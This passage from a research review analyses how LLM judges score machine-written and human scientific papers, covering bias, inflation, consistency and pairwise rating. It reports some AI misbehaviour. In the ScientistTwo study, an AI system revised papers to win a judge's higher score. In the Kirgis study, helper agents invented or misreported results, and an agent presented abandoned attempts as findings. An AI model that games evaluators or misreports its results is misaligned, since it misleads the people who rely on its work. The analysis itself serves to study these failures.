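Later systems score higher. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system built on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The system starts from a published conference paper and its code, looks for a method that beats the published one, and writes a new paper about it. It succeeded on 86 of 107 problems, at an average cost of $3,765. SAR scored both the new papers and the human papers they started from.

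| Source of the problems | Human papers | Mean SAR score | Machine papers | Mean SAR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, accepted | 5 | 5.2 | 4 | 5.4 |
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted | 38 | 5.5 | 33 | 5.6 |
| ICML 2026, spotlight (highlighted papers) | 64 | 6.1 | 49 | 5.7 |

Nam and colleagues emphasise that the machine papers beat accepted papers from ICLR by 0.2 points and from NeurIPS by 0.1, but the ICLR lead is based on a handful of papers. Across all 107 human papers the average is about 5.8, slightly above the machine's 5.7. The machine average also leaves out the 21 failures. By Nam and colleagues' count, SAR would accept 94 of the 107 human papers and 62 machine papers, or 58% of the problems attempted. The comparison included no rejected human papers. SAR separated accepted from rejected papers so little in 2025 that a near tie with accepted papers is weaker evidence than it sounds.

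The system also revised its drafts to score higher with another LLM judge, ScholarPeer. On the ICML problems, two rounds of revision raised ScholarPeer's average score from 5.2 to 7.6, but SAR's only from 5.6 to 5.7. However, SAR recommended 69% of the revised papers for acceptance, up from 49% before revision.

Two other results are more encouraging. In an artifact audit of 49 papers, rerunning the code reproduced every reported score, and every method section matched its code. The system had already used similar checks to correct its papers, but without that correction 39 of 50 method sections still matched. Nine experienced human reviewers also compared the system's papers on 33 NeurIPS problems with accepted human papers. On average, they rated the two equal overall, with the system's experiments slightly better and its methods slightly worse. This human comparison is better evidence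 than another SAR average, although Nam and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers knew which papers were which.

How high a paper scores still depends heavily on the judge. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports scores from two newer LLM judges for the same five machine papers. Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 5.4, and Muse Wonder gave them 4.1. Gemini judged all five good enough for a workshop, while Muse Wonder called them borderline in seven of its ten reviews. Neither clearly recommended any of them for a main conference.

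### Asking people who had already studied the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were still unpublished, so that an agent could not find the answers online. One question was about how to control a language model's personality traits, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data meets data unlike what it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus GPUs. An author of each original paper, rather than a general reviewer, then graded the result on a conference form.

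| | Personality traits | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both reviewers thought the agent's first ideas were reasonable and close to their own. But the agent dropped the ambitious ones after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then wrote up the failures as findings. In the second paper, it tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". It also spent less than half of its model budget on each question, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

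Unlike many of the ResearchArena papers, these seem to report their results honestly. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no hidden or misrepresented results. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The agent also did all the engineering, except that people had to fix one software bug.

The test covered only two questions. The reviewers were co-authors of the study and knew that a machine had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers and might have preferred them. Both experts found the machine papers poor, but nobody graded the original human papers in the same way, so the scores don't measure a gap between machine and human work. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews so that others can check them, and they disclose that some of their core team already doubted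 that AI would soon take over AI research.

SAR was also used in this study, as one of the tools the agent could consult. It was far more lenient than the other outside tools and recommended accepting early drafts. The agent's own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agent gave SAR's verdict too much weight and cited it in its final reports.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, although this agent did find a real dataset to test on. They plan further runs with Opus 5 and Fable 5. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the models in this study were already older than those used in most of the research the survey covers.

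## LLM-REVal: machine and human papers matched by topic

Scoring human and machine papers with the same LLM judge, as Zhang and colleagues did with SAR, removes any error that affects both kinds equally, but it doesn't help if the judge gives machine papers higher scores than human papers of equal merit. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in *LLM-REVal* by simulating a conference in which language models wrote half the papers and did all the reviewing.

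### A conference with invented results

Li and colleagues collected 100 human-written ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics, such as reasoning, code generation and continual learning. ICLR had accepted 41 of them. For each submission, a program used the paper's keywords to produce a machine-written paper in the same area. DeepSeek-R1 generated ideas using Si and colleagues' prompts, and the program kept the top-ranked idea. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote the paper section by section in ICLR's template, and the program deleted references it couldn't find online.

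For the machine papers, the model predicted experimental results and presented them as findings, without anyone running the experiments. The gains it reported were capped at those of the matched human paper. Li and colleagues did this because they found that coding models could not yet complete such projects unaided and that repeated attempts would take too long. They also note that reviewers rarely check code and that only about half of the papers accepted at ICLR 2024 had released their code.

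That is a fair account of how reviewers work, but a paper with invented results has no merit as research, so the simulation can only compare write-ups. The cap also limits only the size of the improvements, so invented results can still fit the paper's hypothesis more neatly than real ones, which often include exceptions.

The two papers in a pair share keywords but not an idea. Li and colleagues chose not to give the model the human paper's idea, partly because the model might have misunderstood it. A machine paper could therefore score higher because of its idea, its invented results or its prose.

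### One model in every role

DeepSeek-R1 also ran the review, playing three reviewers, the author and the area chair. The reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10 and scored it again after the simulated author replied, and then the area chair added a score. The final score was the average of all seven, and a paper needed at least 6 to be accepted.

These seven scores are much less independent than scores from seven people, and the discussion doesn't always make sense. In one example from Li and colleagues, the author promised improvements without making any, and one reviewer raised the score from 4 to 5 but described the change as a reduction.

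Before the simulation, Li and colleagues tested the judge on 100 human papers from ICLR 2025. Its decisions matched ICLR's 73.7% of the time, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.50. But they chose 50 rejected papers with human scores from 1 to 4 and 50 accepted papers with scores from 6 to 9. This left out borderline papers, which are common at ICLR and the hardest to judge, so both figures would probably be lower for ordinary submissions.

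### Machine papers came out ahead

| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Human papers | Machine papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Share of matched pairs won (8% tied) | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Rejected papers that went on to revision: number, mean score | 35, 5.66 | 22, 5.79 |
| Mean score after one revision | 6.02 | 6.09 |

If the judge were equally likely to favor either paper, a split as uneven as 66 to 26 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Li and colleagues repeated the reviews with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and a small version of Gemini 2.5 and report the same pattern each time, so the machine papers' lead does not depend on DeepSeek judging its own writing.

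A lead of only 0.28 points in mean score can produce a large difference in acceptance rates (49% against 78%) because the judge scores most papers close to 6, the acceptance threshold. Even the machine papers it rejected averaged 5.79.

The judge was also generous to the human papers, which had averaged 5.41 from ICLR's own reviewers.

Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 revise the rejected papers in response to the reviews, then resubmitted them, for up to five revisions. Scores rose for both machine and human papers. However, low scores tend to rise on a second scoring even without revision, and the study had no control group of unrevised papers. Human annotators did judge that the first revision of the machine papers had made improvements on 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could fix.

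### What people thought of the same papers

Higher scores show favouritism only if the machine papers were no better. To check, Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the judge had favoured the machine paper most (6.5 against 5.68 on average) and asked 13 annotators which paper was better. Seven of the annotators had reviewed before, and three had co-authored the study. Two annotators read each pair without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the machine paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

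These percentages come from only 30 judgements, of which 17 were for the human paper, 10 were for the machine paper and 3 were ties. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would happen about a quarter of the time (two-sided sign test without ties, p ≈ 0.25). The evidence is weaker still because the two judgements of each pair are not independent. Agreement between annotators was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

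Choosing the most extreme pairs also exaggerates the judge's error. Suppose a judge has no bias, but its random errors are as large as the real differences between papers. On average, half of any gap it reports will be error. The largest gaps will contain the largest errors in the machine papers' favour, so these 15 pairs would make even this judge look biased.

However, the other half of each gap would be real, so people should still have preferred the machine papers more often than not. If they preferred the machine paper 60% of the time, the chance of their choosing it 10 times or fewer out of 27 would be about 1%, or somewhat higher because the judgements are related. The result is therefore some evidence that the judge overrated these machine papers. It doesn't show that people prefer the human papers in general, since nobody compared the other 85 pairs.

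Li and colleagues also removed figures, references and appendices from the papers the annotators read, to hide clues about authorship. They acknowledge that this may have made the human papers in particular look less complete. If so, the comparison understates how good the human papers were.

### Does the judge reward the prose?

Li and colleagues think writing style explains part of the machine papers' advantage. The machine papers were 17% shorter, with shorter sentences, longer words and fewer subordinate clauses. Their vocabulary was also more varied. Distinct words made up 43% of the text, compared with 26% in the human papers. Across all 200 papers, most of these features correlated weakly with the score. The strongest correlation was 0.28, for vocabulary variety.

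These correlations don't show that the judge rewards a varied vocabulary. Machine papers scored higher and had a more varied vocabulary, so score and vocabulary would be correlated across the whole set even if the judge ignored vocabulary. Correlations within the human papers alone would be more informative.

The polishing experiment is better evidence. Li and colleagues had a language model reword human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content. The average score rose as the model reworded more of the text, from 5.69 to 5.94 with 40% reworded. That gain is almost as large as the machine papers' lead. Some of it may again come from scoring weak papers a second time, since these papers started below the human average of 5.94. Polishing may also have made the papers clearer, which human reviewers would reward too, but no people rated the polished versions.

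Laurito and colleagues isolated the effect of the prose more fully in *AI-AI Bias* (2024). They had models write new abstracts for existing papers and asked models to choose between the original abstract and the new one. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data from five models, including GPT-4, and found that they chose the machine abstract about 61% of the time. The true preference may be stronger, because models often chose according to which text came first. The experiment showed every pair in both orders, so these choices pull the figure towards 50%.

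The models chose their own abstracts 60.5% of the time and other models' abstracts 61.5% of the time, so they did not favour their own writing in particular. The test would probably have detected a preference of five percentage points or more for their own abstracts. Choosing a judge and a writing model from different companies may therefore not remove the bias. A possible reason, from Wataoka and colleagues (cited by Żatuchin), is that LLM judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it.

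LLM-REVal suggests a second bias, against human papers on critical subjects such as risks, fairness and limitations. By the third round the judge had accepted every machine paper, but it still rejected 5% of the human papers after five revisions. Li and colleagues say that human experts considered these rejected papers valuable, but ICLR's reviewers had given them only about 5 out of 10, just below the acceptance threshold, and ICLR had accepted only one. Human papers with more negative words in their abstracts also scored lower, but the word list includes neutral technical terms such as "sparsity". Li and colleagues describe this comparison as a broad check, not a causal test.

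### Real reviews show little favouritism

Sharma and colleagues looked for the same bias in real ICLR reviews, using their word-frequency estimates to find papers and reviews with a lot of LLM-written text. The papers reported human research written up with AI help, so the test covers LLM-written prose rather than machine research.

The apparent bias toward papers with LLM text shrank when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, which removes differences between papers. Reviews with LLM text gave all papers higher scores, and before this comparison the increase was 0.38 points larger for papers that also had LLM text. Within the same paper, the difference was 0.10 points and fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). They found no significant effect among accepted papers either.

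Their explanation is that reviews with LLM text are more lenient toward weak papers, and that papers with LLM text are more often weak. When they had GPT-4o write entire reviews, it gave almost every paper between 6 and 7. Suppose a judge gives every paper a 6.5. A paper that people rated 3 gains 3.5 points, while one they rated 6 gains half a point, so the judge will seem to favor any group with more weak papers. The GPT-4o reviews were indeed 0.63 points more lenient toward papers with LLM text across all ICLR 2025 submissions, but no more lenient toward them among accepted papers.

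A judge that gives every paper about the same score can hide one group's weakness, but this doesn't fully explain the results in LLM-REVal because it can't make the weaker group win 66% of pairs. Either the machine papers were better as write-ups, which the small human check gives some reason to doubt, or the judge rewarded something about them that people didn't.

Sharma and colleagues also do not rule out a small bias. Few papers contained much LLM text, and in one analysis they still found about half a point of extra leniency toward papers of middling quality.

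### Two comparisons that human papers won

Machine papers scored lower than human papers at the 2025 International Conference on AI Scientists, which was open to both. *An AI-Driven Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes AiraXiv, the website that handled the submissions. Three AI reviewers scored each paper, and a human expert decided whether to accept it. The experts accepted 26 of the 82 machine papers (31.7%) and 16 of the 32 human papers (50.0%), though the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07).

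The AI reviewers also gave machine papers lower average scores than human papers, both among those the experts accepted and among those they rejected. If the AI reviewers had strongly favoured machine papers, those papers should have scored higher. Pan and colleagues conclude that the AI reviewers did not systematically favour them. The evidence is limited because each group had only 16 human papers and the size of the difference is not reported, but the papers and decisions were real.

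The AI scores predicted the experts' decisions with an AUC of 0.78. That figure may be too high if the experts read the AI reviews before deciding.

In the other, much larger comparison, *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 390 machine papers with human papers, mostly on the same research problem. Of the machine papers, 143 came from FARS and 247 were submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research done mainly by AI. Two LLM judges scored all the papers. CycleReviewer, a model trained on real peer reviews, scored the human paper higher in 68.5% of pairs. The AI Scientist's reviewer, running on a small open model, did so in 61.5%. Both figures count a tie as half a win.

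Every human paper had been accepted by a leading venue, so the human papers should have won easily. But even with a stronger model, the AI Scientist's reviewer had an AUC of only 0.65 when separating accepted from rejected human papers. The 61.5% result therefore suggests that the judge rated the machine papers much like rejected human submissions. If the machine papers were actually worse than those submissions, the judge may still have overrated them.

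Two features of the study could have favored the human papers. Most of the human papers paired with FARS papers dated from 2024 or earlier, so they may have been in the judges' training data. Oh and colleagues also had to reconstruct most of the Agents4Science papers from PDFs, which may have made them look untidy.

Oh and colleagues focused on what LLM judges miss. They devised six measures of a paper's coherence, such as whether its sections and tables are mentioned elsewhere in the text and whether later sections repeat earlier ones. Combined, these measures identified the machine paper in 85.9% of pairs. Human papers that ICLR's reviewers had scored lower also tended to do worse on them. Some of the weaknesses that human reviewers penalise are therefore common in machine papers, but the LLM judges' scores separated machine papers from human ones much less well than these measures did.

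### How the results can fit together

| Study | Machine papers | Human papers | Judge | Scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Written from keywords, with invented results | ICLR submissions, 41% accepted | General models with reviewing instructions | Machine |
| Pan and colleagues | Conference submissions | Submissions to the same conference | Two specialised review models and an agent | Human |
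| Oh and colleagues | FARS and Agents4Science papers | Accepted at leading venues | CycleReviewer and the AI Scientist's reviewer | Human |

Differences between the papers judged probably explain much of the disagreement. FARS runs real experiments, and an LLM judge can detect their weaknesses in the papers. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the model could invent results without such weaknesses. Oh and colleagues also compared their machine papers with much stronger human papers than Li and colleagues did.

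The judges also differ. A model trained on real reviews may have learned to penalise what human reviewers penalise, while a general model, such as the AI Scientist's reviewer, depends more on the wording of its instructions. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three newer models on ICLR 2026 submissions and found that conclusions about automated reviewing may depend substantially on which model is used.

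All these results are consistent with judges whose scores mostly follow a paper's visible quality but include a small bonus, perhaps a quarter of a point, for machine-written prose. At the AI Scientists conference, the median AI score was above 4.5 for accepted papers and about 3.0 for rejected ones, so a bonus of that size would rarely change the order of a good paper and a bad one. But it could easily decide a close comparison. In Nam and colleagues' study, SAR scored Google's machine papers 0.1 points higher than accepted NeurIPS papers, and a bonus half the size of the polishing effect would be enough to produce that lead.

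## ICLR 2026: LLM scores and human scores for the same submissions

ICLR 2026 is a good test of whether LLM scores can be compared directly with human scores, because several research teams had language models review some of the submissions that people had already reviewed. The broadest of these studies, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), uses AI-generated reviews, including ones the researchers produced and ones ICLR's reviewers had submitted.

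To find the AI-written reviews that had been submitted, Baumann and colleagues used a detector made by the company Pangram, which had labelled 15,899 of the conference's 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. They checked the labels against 58 cases in which authors had accused a particular review of being AI-written. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and 2 as fully human, so the detector seems to catch most of the obvious cases. The complaints are weaker evidence about false alarms, but an earlier evaluation found almost none among reviews from ICLR 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed.

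The labels apply only to a review's text. A reviewer may have had a model write the comments and still chosen the score.

### Two or three points too high

Baumann and colleagues generated their own AI reviews by having GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the same 60 randomly chosen submissions. They gave the models the verdicts from ICLR's 2026 form, so the scores use the same numbering as the human reviews, and told them to keep "incredibly high standards". GPT-5.1 still averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while the human reviewers averaged 4.3. On ICLR's scale, the human average is just below the acceptance threshold, and GPT-5.1's is close to a clear accept.

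Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, found the same inflation in a random sample of 50 submissions. They collected the version of each paper that reviewers first saw, because a revised version may already have fixed the faults that reviewers criticized.

| Judge | Mean for 21 accepted papers | Mean for 29 rejected papers | Gap | Correlation with the mean human rating |
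|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 | – |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

GPT-5 gave rejected papers a higher average score than people gave accepted ones. AI-generated papers scored by GPT-5 could therefore average a full point above the human ratings of accepted papers and still be no better than the average rejected paper.

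Llama and Qwen gave nearly every paper an 8, so their scores contain almost no information about which papers ICLR accepted. GPT-5's scores contain some. The gap between its scores for accepted and rejected papers is little more than half the human gap, but its scores also vary less. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the AUC is about 0.75 for GPT-5 and 0.87 for human reviewers.

Not every model scores papers higher than human reviewers do. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* compared three newer models on 300 submissions: 100 that ICLR rejected, 100 that it accepted as posters and 100 that it chose for talks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same medians as the human reviewers, 6 for accepted papers and 4 for rejected ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's medians were 8 and 6. Each model's medians for accepted and rejected papers were one level apart on the rating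 scale, but no model scored the talks significantly higher than the posters. Human reviewers did, with medians of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters.

The published test statistics comparing accepted and rejected papers are consistent with a sample half the stated size. If the sample was that size, they correspond to an AUC of 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for human scores.

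Outside machine learning, LLM reviewers can be much too harsh. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles that leading journals, including Nature and Cell, had published. Three quarters of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection, with rates ranging from 17.5% for the most lenient model to 100% for the harshest.

How far LLM scores are above or below human scores depends on the model, so no standard correction can convert one into the other. A correction for one version of a model may also fail for the next. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) warns against treating LLM scores as stable measurements of quality and recommends validating the acceptance threshold in any deployment. Baumann and colleagues found that even with a fixed judge, cosmetic rewriting by a language model raised papers' AI scores without improving the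 science.

### What a correlation of 0.15 means

In Baumann and colleagues' sample, AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with individual human ratings. Two human ratings of the same paper were correlated about as weakly, at 0.14 in the sample and 0.18 across the whole conference.

Jiang and Ng found a much higher correlation between human reviewers, 0.41, for ICLR 2025. They presumably used final ratings, which reviewers could revise after seeing each other's comments, while reviewers gave the 2026 ratings before the discussion. The first-round variances that Arbuzov and colleagues estimated for 2025 imply a correlation of about 0.19, close to the 2026 figure.

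The two AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other. If they agreed only because both sets of scores reflected the qualities that human reviewers also notice, the expected correlation would be a little over 0.2. This is the product of their separate correlations with human ratings (0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.12 for Claude), divided by the correlation between two human ratings (0.14). Evidently something else affects both models' scores, either a shared error or merits that people overlook. All these figures are rough because the sample was 60 papers.

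### Predicting a decision that the scores helped to make

Baumann and colleagues then used the reviews that ICLR had received to test whether human or AI scores better predicted acceptance. On the 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710.

Much of the human lead comes from having more reviews, since averaging more ratings removes more noise. By a rough calculation from the published totals, papers in this set averaged about 2.5 human reviews and 1.4 AI reviews. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUC was 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores, so the gap shrank from 0.11 to 0.05.

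As in Jiang and Ng's test of SAR, the area chairs had read the ratings before deciding, which can greatly raise the ratings' AUC. If reviewers chose their ratings by rolling dice and an area chair accepted the papers with the highest averages, the ratings would predict the decisions perfectly, with an AUC of 1, even though they contained no information about the papers. A flawless judge whose scores the area chair never saw would have an AUC of about 0.5 in this case.

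Most comparisons of LLM and human scores, including the two other ICLR comparisons above, give the human scores this unfair advantage because the researchers generate the LLM scores after the decision. Baumann and colleagues' comparison is fairer because area chairs received both kinds of review. But an area chair who suspected that a review was machine-written may have given it less weight, which would lower the AUC of the AI scores regardless of their quality.

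### The same paper ten times

A language model may also score the same paper differently from one review to the next. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues had language models review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for about a third.

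Voss calls this a failure at a reviewer's most basic task, but ten identical scores is a demanding standard. If all papers were equally easy to score consistently, a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would give ten identical scores for only about 54% of papers. Depending on the model, the ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. Two human reviewers of the same ICLR 2025 paper typically differed by about 1.6 points in the first round.

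*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) also found good repeatability. Two reviews of a paper by the same language model differed by between 0.12 and 0.81 points on average, depending on the model. But repeatable scores are of no use if every paper gets the same score, and three of the six AI reviewers showed little separation between papers. Their scores averaged between 7.7 and 8.4 across the 150 papers, and they rated at least 96% of them a weak accept or better.

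### Why a panel of models helps so little

Averaging several judges' scores removes the errors that differ between judges but keeps the errors they share. For example, suppose a fluent but weak paper deserves a 4 and a clumsy but sound one deserves a 6. Three judges all tend to overrate fluent papers by two points and underrate clumsy ones by one, and each judge also makes different small errors.

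| Paper | Deserved score | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but weak | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Clumsy but sound | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Averaging the scores cancels out the judges' separate errors but still puts the wrong paper first. Only Judge C ranked the two papers correctly. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every score would not correct the order, because the error the judges share is different for each paper.

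More generally, suppose each of *k* judges has errors with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the error in their average is

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *k*)

With independent errors (*ρ* = 0), eight judges reduce the variance to an eighth. If *ρ* is 0.3, eight judges reduce it only to 39%, as 2.6 independent judges would, and a hundred judges reduce it only to 31%.

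The results for real panels are similar. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested up to eight LLMs from different model families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individual models agreed with human reviewers as well as other people did, but all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. "Error" means a departure from human judgement, so a real fault that only the models noticed would count as an error. Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, such as a more varied set of models, but none both made the judgements independent again and improved the panel's scores.

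According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), the models' ratings moved closer together when they read each other's reviews, but no closer to human ratings. The study also had nine AI systems act as area chairs. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. The human reviews had an advantage here too, because the conference had based its decisions on them.

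LLM judges can disagree widely even when they share errors. At Agents4Science 2025, three AI reviewers scored the submissions on a six-point scale and averaged 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2. *Research Analysis*, an online study of these scores, found that a paper's highest and lowest scores were 2.4 points apart on average, and at least three points apart for 49% of papers. Much of that gap comes from the difference in the reviewers' averages, the highest of which was 1.9 points above the lowest. The reviewers agreed more closely on the order of the papers, with an average correlation of 0.48, a figure Baumann and colleagues cite from a paper about the conference.

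A judge dominates the average when its scores vary more from paper to paper than the other judges' scores do. *Research Analysis* argues that the generous reviewer dominates because it uses bigger numbers, but a judge that adds two points to every paper raises all the averages equally and doesn't change the order of the papers.

### Useful comments, right order, right level

An LLM reviewer that writes useful comments may still rank papers incorrectly, and even one that ranks them correctly may give scores that are too high or too low. The strongest results in favour of AI reviewing are about comments.

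King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. GPT-5.5 compared the AI and human reviews and rated the AI ones better on every criterion. The AI reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

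A language model may favour another model's prose, so King and Worthington also tested the result by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. Former journal editors then compared some of the reviews without knowing who had written them. They chose the AI review 26 times out of 30, according to the Chinese news report *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (新智元, 2026).

This is good evidence that authors can get better comments from a current model than from a well-paid expert. But rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard, so the result isn't evidence about scores.

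Other tests of comments are less one-sided. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, the project page of a reviewing tool, reports that GPT-5.2's reviews matched or beat the top-rated human review on 48.6% of papers, based on expert scientists' judgments of every comment. It also reports a precision of 59.8% for SAR, so about two in five of SAR's comments did not hold up. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for people, but missed more than half of the human concerns classed as essential.

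Pooling several models works better for finding errors than for scoring. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers and found that the best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of them. Six models together caught 83.3%. An error that only one model finds still goes on the combined list, whereas one model's score would be outweighed by the other five in an average.

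Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the number of comments shows which of two papers is stronger. They paired strong papers with weak ones and counted how often the weak paper drew more comments. With OpenAIReview using GPT-5.5, this happened in 83% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. However, the pairs came from opposite extremes, such as the most cited papers and rejected papers that never appeared anywhere else. Accuracy was 66% (95% confidence interval 40% to 89%) when papers highlighted by a conference were paired with papers it had rejected. All the papers dated from 2021 and 2022, so the models' training data may have included some of them and information about their reputations.

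Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, trained models specifically to predict acceptance. Their best model for ICLR was trained only on page images and final decisions. On a test set in which half the papers had been accepted, it predicted 68% of decisions correctly, with an AUC of 0.736. Some decisions are partly luck, and Konan and colleagues estimate from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment that even an ideal predictor would get only about 80% right. But the model did little better than guessing on papers with middling human ratings. At ICLR's real acceptance rate, only 47% of the model's predicted acceptances would be correct.

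In the same study, changing how GPT-5.5 read the ICLR papers greatly changed how many it accepted but barely changed how well it ranked them. It accepted 74% when it read page images, with an AUC of 0.69, and 10% when it worked as a coding agent with both text and images, with an AUC of 0.67. Someone who saw only the acceptance rates would think they came from two very different sets of papers.

Bringing LLM scores closer to the human mean can make their ranking of papers less accurate. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) tested different instructions on 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024. Telling the models to score lower and giving them past scores for reference brought the mean closest to the human one but lowered the rank correlation. Averaging repeated runs can improve the ranking while leaving the scores at the wrong level. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms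 for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), averaging five runs of GPT-4o-mini on papers' abstracts raised the rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.48, but agreement with the real decisions at a cutoff of 6 stayed near zero (a kappa of 0.05). Moving the cutoff to match the real rejection rate raised the kappa to about 0.3.

PaperScorer may overrate polished machine papers, just as SAR may overrate fluent ones. When Konan and colleagues shrank each paper into a single image, software could read only about 30% of the text, yet PaperScorer trained on such images lost 2.2 points of accuracy. Its scores therefore probably depend partly on layout and figures.

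## Project APE: machine papers in pairwise contests with journal articles

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) at the University of Zurich has an LLM judge compare papers two at a time and pick a winner, instead of rating each paper out of 10. A formula then turns the results into a rating for each paper. A judge that scores every paper two or three points too high may still be able to pick the better of two, and the project relies on this.

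The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched the project because nobody rigorously studies the effects of most government policies. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, chooses a policy question, downloads public data, analyses it and writes the paper. If it can't find the data, it is supposed to switch questions rather than invent data. Eleven models from seven companies rank the ideas, review the drafts, check the code and judge the contests.

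### How a contest works

The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, isn't told which papers a machine wrote. Its instructions, which Zampa (2026) describes in *Following the Crowd*, are to reward novel questions, credible methods (even when they find no effect) and openness about limitations, and to penalise weak methods and shallow analysis. The model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because language models often favour a paper for its position in the pair.

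The lab chose a Google model as the judge so that Claude would not be judging its own papers, but Żatuchin's reanalysis suggests that this may not remove a bias towards machine-written prose. Papers that fail an integrity check also receive extra "virtual" losses, so the rating does not reflect the judge's opinion alone.

The human papers are 43 articles from 2025 and 2026. Nine come from the *American Economic Review*, one of the five most prestigious journals in economics, and 34 from the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, a leading journal in its field.

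### From wins to ratings

A thousand papers make about 500,000 possible pairs, and the project runs about 50 contests a day. It therefore needs a way to rank papers that have never met. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every paper a strength *s* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>)

If A beats B three times out of four, A is three times as strong as B. If B also beats C three times out of four, A is nine times as strong as C and should beat it 90% of the time, even if the two are never compared. A computer finds the strengths that make all the observed results most likely.

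Elo ratings, familiar from chess, put the same formula on another scale. A paper's rating *R* is 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*s*), plus any constant, so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

The formula also works in reverse. If machine papers win 3.5% of their contests with human papers, the gap between the two groups is

400 × log<sub>10</sub>(0.965 / 0.035) = 576 points

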